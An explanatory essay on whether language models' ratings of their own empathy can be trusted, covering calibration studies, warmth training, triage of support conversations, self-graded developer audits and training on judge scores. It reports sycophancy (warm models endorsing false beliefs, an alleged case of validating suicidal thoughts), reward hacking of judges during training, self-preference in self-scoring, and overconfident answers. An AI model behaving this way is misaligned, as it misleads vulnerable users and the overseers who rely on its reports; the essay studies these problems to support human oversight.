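Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested something similar on tasks where models usually report only their confidence. Twelve models attempted 38 tasks. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with its effort, understanding, ability and three emotional qualities, such as how pleasant the task was. The researchers then checked how well each rating separated wrong answers from right ones.

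The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a less favourable rating than a randomly chosen right one (50% is guessing). Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors better than ratings of confidence. On the standard tasks, choosing the best single question for each model raised AUROC by 10.1 percentage points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. The emotional questions added little. Averaging all seven ratings made the predictions worse than using confidence alone, but a statistical model that learned the weights from correct answers improved them.

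Every model in this study rated its own answers, and the ratings weren't blind because the model gave them together with the answer. Some tasks were about emotion, such as recognising feelings or choosing the best action in an emotional situation, but these had fixed correct answers and were usually multiple-choice. The paper acknowledges that it barely covers open-ended writing and dialogue, and that it has no human ratings for comparison. Failures were also harder to predict on subjective tasks than on objective ones, which is discouraging for empathy ratings.

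The closest equivalent for emotional support might be to ask the model how well it understood the person's situation, or how much of its reply would fit anyone with a similar problem, and then fit weights that predict human ratings from its answers. Nobody seems to have tried this. Fitting several weights would also take more human ratings than shifting every self-rating by the same amount.

### Why a correction expires

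Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that the answers people rated come from the same source as the answers the hospital wants to assess. A new model breaks this assumption because both the model that writes the answers and the model that scores them have changed.

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example switches to a better model. People would rate its answers 4.6 on average, and the model would rate them 4.9. Subtracting the old correction of 0.7 from 4.9 gives 4.2, so the hospital would conclude that empathy had risen by 0.4 points when it had risen by 0.8. The old correction is now too large because the scale stops at 5, which has narrowed the gap between the two ratings to 0.3.

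A correction can also stop working when the model stays the same but different people start using it. Roshanaei and colleagues found that GPT-4o overrated empathy more for stories about bad events than for stories about good ones. A correction based on a bereavement service would probably be too large for a service where people mostly share good news. The correction also depends on who rates the answers, since psychiatrists and volunteers gave the same chatbots quite different scores. A new language changes both the answers and the people who read them. In the lupus study in Howcroft and colleagues' review, patients' ratings gave ChatGPT's answers a large lead in English but hardly any in Chinese.

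*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction that remains unbiased even when the new answers differ from the old ones, under what it calls a mild assumption about the judge. For empathy, such an assumption would presumably have to rule out the judge misrating the new answers more often than the old ones. A hospital can't check that without new human ratings.

It therefore makes sense to draw a new random sample after any of these changes and replace the old correction with the new one, even if the two don't differ significantly. With 50 ratings before and 50 after, and the same standard deviation of 0.9, the gap would have to change by about half a point for the hospital to have an 80% chance of noticing.

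## When can a model's report of its own empathy be trusted in sensitive settings?

How far to trust a model's rating of its own empathy depends on how the rating will be used. A user may want reassurance, a service may need to decide which conversations a human should read, and a developer may publish the ratings or train a model on them.

### "Do you understand how I feel?"

Suppose a man whose wife has just died tells a chatbot about his week and asks whether it understands how he feels. He may be asking whether the chatbot feels anything, which nobody can check, or whether its messages come across as understanding, which he can judge best himself. Or he may be asking whether it has understood his situation, and the chatbot's answer to that question could in principle tell him something new.

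It won't tell him much if the chatbot says yes to nearly everyone. Suppose it grasps the situation in 80% of conversations, and says yes 98% of the time when it has and 95% of the time when it hasn't. Hearing a yes then raises the chance that it has understood from 80% to 80.5%:

0.8 × 0.98 / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.805

Wrongly claiming to understand a user's situation is more harmful than wrongly denying it, because the user may act on advice that fits someone else's situation. Users would learn more by asking the chatbot to describe their situation in its own words, since they can spot the mistakes.

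A modest answer isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's pre-release tests, reports that the model's answers often include a caveat that it can't introspect reliably. But that caveat is also a self-description, and it could also come from training. Opus 5's ratings of its own sentiment in interviews were among the highest of any model Anthropic had tested, while the mood it displayed in training and use was similar to that of earlier models. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases where Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These findings aren't about empathy, but they are a reason not to treat a sincere-sounding yes or no as a measurement.

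### A warm answer can still be wrong

Even if the widower is right to feel understood, the advice may be bad. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly. They had GPT-4o write warmer versions of ChatGPT's answers in 1,617 real conversations. The instructions, printed in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to preserve all factual details and add little.

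The researchers then tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often. (The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

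To test whether any extra training would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals, or better, which suggests that warmth caused the damage.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control and reached a different conclusion. They trained three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same collection. One version of each model learned from warm rewrites and another from ChatGPT's original answers. The table shows the average change in accuracy on three tests that both teams used (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), calculated from the rounded results:

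| Model | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |
| Average | −6.3 points | −5.9 points |

Training on the warm answers did slightly more harm than training on the original ones in two models, and much less harm in the third. Judging by these results, most of the loss came from training on this collection, whichever version of the answers was used.

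The two controls may explain the disagreement. ChatGPT's ordinary answers are probably warmer than the cold rewrites, and training on short, direct answers may itself protect accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested emotional questions only on versions of their models that had no neutral control, so they did not test Ibrahim and colleagues' result for sad users, the largest for any single emotion or relationship, against one.

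An empathy score doesn't show how accurate a model is. Shi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two different instructions to be very warm, and GPT-4o gave its counselling answers nearly the same empathy scores, 4.69 and 4.67 out of 5. But the model got 34% of medical reasoning questions right under one instruction and 22% under the other, compared with 43% under a plain instruction. A hospital that looked only at empathy scores would see almost no difference between the two warm versions.

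### Good ratings and no recommendation

Therapists also seem to distinguish a good answer from a trustworthy service. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Without mentioning AI, they then asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers.

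The therapists rated all three models' answers higher than the human ones on every quality, including whether they were supportive, respectful and professionally acceptable, though some of the differences were weak by the study's strictest standard. Yet only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot to patients for general information. For the kind of advice a patient gets in therapy, 70% were "extremely unlikely" to recommend one, and one of the 23 therapists was somewhat likely to.

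The therapists' ratings needn't be inconsistent with their preference for human therapists. The researchers had checked every answer for harmful content beforehand, so the ratings couldn't reflect the rare, dangerous answer that many therapists said they worried about. One therapist reported that several clients had had terrible experiences when they reached out in a crisis and got a chatbot. Therapists may also be protecting their profession, but that wouldn't explain why about three-quarters of the public participants preferred a human therapist too.

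The human answers came from a message board, where therapists may not have done their best work, and nobody rated "empathy" by name. Still, if therapists who like the models' answers won't recommend the models, a model's high ratings of its own answers should not persuade a clinic to use it.

### Choosing which conversations a person reads

A support service might have its model score every conversation from 1 to 5 and call a human whenever the score falls below 3. Missing a bad conversation matters more than a false alarm, which takes only a few minutes of someone's time. Lenient scoring makes such misses very likely. GPT-4o's scores for its own replies averaged 5.00 in Badawi and colleagues' study, so this system would almost never call a human.

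The service can avoid that problem by sending its staff the lowest-rated tenth of conversations, whatever their scores. Then only the ranking matters. Suppose the staff can read 100 of every 1,000 conversations and want to find the 100 that people would rate worst. If both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution, the number they find depends on the correlation between them:

| Correlation with human ratings | Worst 100 conversations found by reading the lowest-rated 100 |
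|---|---|
| −0.25 | 4 |
| 0 (same as choosing at random) | 10 |
| 0.25 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 51 |

With a correlation of 0.50, the staff would find about three times as many bad conversations as they would by reading at random, but would still miss 68 of them.

The case for giving an unvalidated self-rating no weight is that the service doesn't know which row of the table applies. In Badawi and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with experts' scores, but the replies were by several other writers and varied widely in quality. If a model gives all its own replies a 5, its scores can't rank them, and the second row applies. Model judges may also be worst at spotting what the service is looking for. For example, Gemini agreed poorly with experts about when a supporter had dismissed someone's feelings. Self-ratings could also hide worse treatment of one group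 of patients, although the evidence for this is weak.

A small validation study may overstate how well a model agrees with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a model judge from a project on software agents. Its developers tuned it until it agreed with people on 80% of 15 cases, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. A service should therefore check its ranking on conversations that nobody used to adjust the instructions.

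One argument for using a model's ratings of its own empathy is that staff who can read only 100 conversations have to choose them somehow, and any positive correlation with human ratings is better than choosing at random. Shi and colleagues provide some support for this. GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and a non-empathetic answer to each of a set of questions, and GPT-4o mini wrote a short neutral one. GPT-4o then picked the more empathetic answer from pairs of these, and its choices matched the order of people's ratings 78% of the time. People agreed more about the order of the answers than about their scores. But the answers were written to differ in empathy, and GPT-4o was less reliable when the difference was subtle, as it would often be among a service's ordinary conversations.

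The reply holds if the service uses low scores to bring in a person but never uses a high score to exempt a conversation from review. The service should also pick some of the conversations it reads at random. With a correlation of 0.50, reading the lowest-rated 70 conversations and a random 30 of the rest would find about 27 of the worst 100, compared with 32 from reading the lowest-rated 100. The random sample would let the service check whether the ranking works and correct the average. If the sample shows no correlation, the staff should go back to reading at random.

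A model's rating of its own empathy should get no weight when it would replace a person's judgment, such as in deciding whether to send a message without review, close a case, or assure a patient that the conversation went well. It should also get no weight if the staff have time to read everything, because then they don't need a ranking.

A system that flags low empathy also needs a separate check for danger. According to Wang and colleagues, the family of a 16-year-old allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his distress and suicidal thoughts. A court would have to establish what happened, but a check for cold responses isn't designed to catch responses that do harm by agreeing too much. The system should refer any sign of suicide risk to a person, whatever the empathy score.

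In some places the law already requires human oversight. Wang and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Illinois prohibits AI systems from independently delivering therapy, making diagnoses or engaging directly with clients unless a licensed professional supervises them. They also reported that Nevada and Utah had recently passed similar laws, and that California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania were considering restrictions. As they describe it, the Illinois rule requires supervision however empathic the system's answers are, so high self-ratings couldn't replace the supervisor. A supervisor could presumably use the ratings to decide which answers to read first.

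### Warmth scores from a developer's own model

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an automated behavioural audit, in which models score test conversations for good and bad traits. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the results, warmth was one of these traits, and the judges were Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. The summary mentions no human check of the warmth scores.

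Readers use such scores mainly to compare models, so leniency does little harm if the same judges score every model. Self-preference is a bigger concern because it raises only the judge's own score. On the trait of being good for the user, the summary lists scores from 7.1 to 7.9, apparently the range across models, with Mythos Preview highest. In the studies of empathy and medical answers, self-preference was about 2 to 4% of the scale, which would be 0.2 to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, or up to half of that range. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview favoured itself, but an outside judge is needed to confirm a lead of that size.

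The practice isn't limited to one trait. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's model was "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude". Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, although outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, also assessed the model. In-house testing isn't a flaw in itself, and a company can check its judge by asking independent people to rate a random sample of the conversations and publishing how well their ratings agree with the judge's.

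A warmth score may not measure empathy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic compared three Claude models on four dimensions, including warmth. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas and offered comfort without judgment, while Opus 4.7 questioned assumptions and warned about risks without being asked. A grieving user might prefer Sonnet's manner, but a user with a dangerous plan would be better off with Opus's. Before relying on a warmth score, a buyer should find out which behaviors raise it, who judged the conversations, and whether the judge has changed since the last release. A more lenient judge could raise the score even if the replies stayed the same.

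### Training a model on its own idea of empathy

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same message, a judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model judges its own replies, training could reinforce its mistakes about empathy.

Not every mistake would. In the method that Shi and colleagues used, each reply's reward depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average:

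reward = (score − group average) / *SD*(group)

As in a choice between two replies, leniency cancels out but extra credit for stock phrases usually doesn't. A constant preference for the model's own writing also cancels out, because the model wrote all the replies. Leniency and self-preference distort a published self-rating the most, but they are fairly harmless here unless they push every score to the maximum, which leaves nothing to learn from. The harmful bias is a difference in taste between the model and people.

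Here is an invented example. People like a warm phrase or two but tire of more, while the judge gives 0.4 points of extra credit for each one:

| Warm phrases in the reply | People's rating | Model's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

A model that starts with one phrase improves at first, but training keeps pushing it towards four, and people like replies with four phrases less than the ones it gave at the start. The developer sees only the self-ratings, which rise throughout.

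Researchers have seen judges' preferences distort training in this way, though not with a model that judged its own empathy. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained on the scores of a small Qwen judge produced overlong replies, repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't used in training, so an outside judge can reveal some of the distortion, but it may miss preferences that most models share, such as a preference for generic warmth.

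A judge that does well in testing may still be unreliable when a model is trained on its scores. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a judge to score how human a reply sounded without seeing the conversation. The judge did reasonably well in isolated tests, but a model trained on its scores learned to sound natural at the expense of logical consistency. Training steers a model toward replies that exploit the judge's weak points, which ordinary replies rarely do.

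The closest test with empathy scores is a small experiment by Shi and colleagues. They trained a Qwen model on 3,000 prompts and used a different model, GLM-4, to score whether it grasped the user's feelings, expressed this warmly and met the user's unspoken need, criteria much like Barrett-Lennard's phases. The reward combined these scores with smaller terms for length and general quality. After training, GPT-4o's empathy scores for the model's counselling answers rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but the model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 35% to 29% and its score on an honesty test fell from 26% to 20%.

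The honesty test had only 125 questions, so that drop could easily be chance, and the researchers trained the model only once. People didn't rate the answers before and after training, so the rise of 0.33 points could reflect a real gain in empathy, more of what model judges like, or both. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a model judges itself. Until someone tests that, a developer who trains a model this way should have people rate replies from several points in training, and stop if the self-ratings keep rising but the human ratings don't.
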